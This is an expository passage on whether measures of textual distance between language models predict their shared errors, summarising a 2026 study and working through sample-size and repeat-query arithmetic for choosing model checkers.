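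A large distance is much less informative. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether differences in ordinary writing predict independent errors. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, adjusted for chance. Their first distance used text embeddings to compare the meanings of answers. After they allowed for accuracy, its rank correlation with shared errors was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Pairs whose answers were furthest apart in meaning shared about as many errors as the closest pairs (0.139 and 0.141 on the adjusted scale).

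The second distance predicted shared errors better. It uses a file compressor, which shrinks two texts more when they are compressed together if they share patterns. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that remained when they scrambled the order of the characters. The result had a rank correlation of −0.15 with shared errors, or −0.22 after they also allowed for differences in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, and shared errors were about half as common among the most distant pairs as among the closest. But a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, so the distance is a weak basis for choosing between two particular models. Before they removed the part that survived scrambling, a larger distance went with slightly more shared errors.

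Earlier evidence on the MMD concerned the gap between two models' accuracies, but models with equal accuracy can share all of their errors or none. Neither the MMD nor an embedding distance can replace grading the models' answers, though the number graded need not be large. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, each gets 50 wrong, and both are wrong on 20. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about five questions, or 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the rate at which both fail is about 2.6% to 6.1%, which excludes 1%. The interval is too wide to rank two candidate checkers whose true rates of shared failure are 4% and 5%. Ranking them would take several thousand questions.

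The tester should also ask the first model every question twice. Suppose both of its answers are wrong on 40 questions, but it and a second model are both wrong on only 20. The second model is then worth having, even though its errors are far from independent of the first model's. If the first model's two answers are both wrong on only 20 questions, using the second model does no better than asking the first one again.
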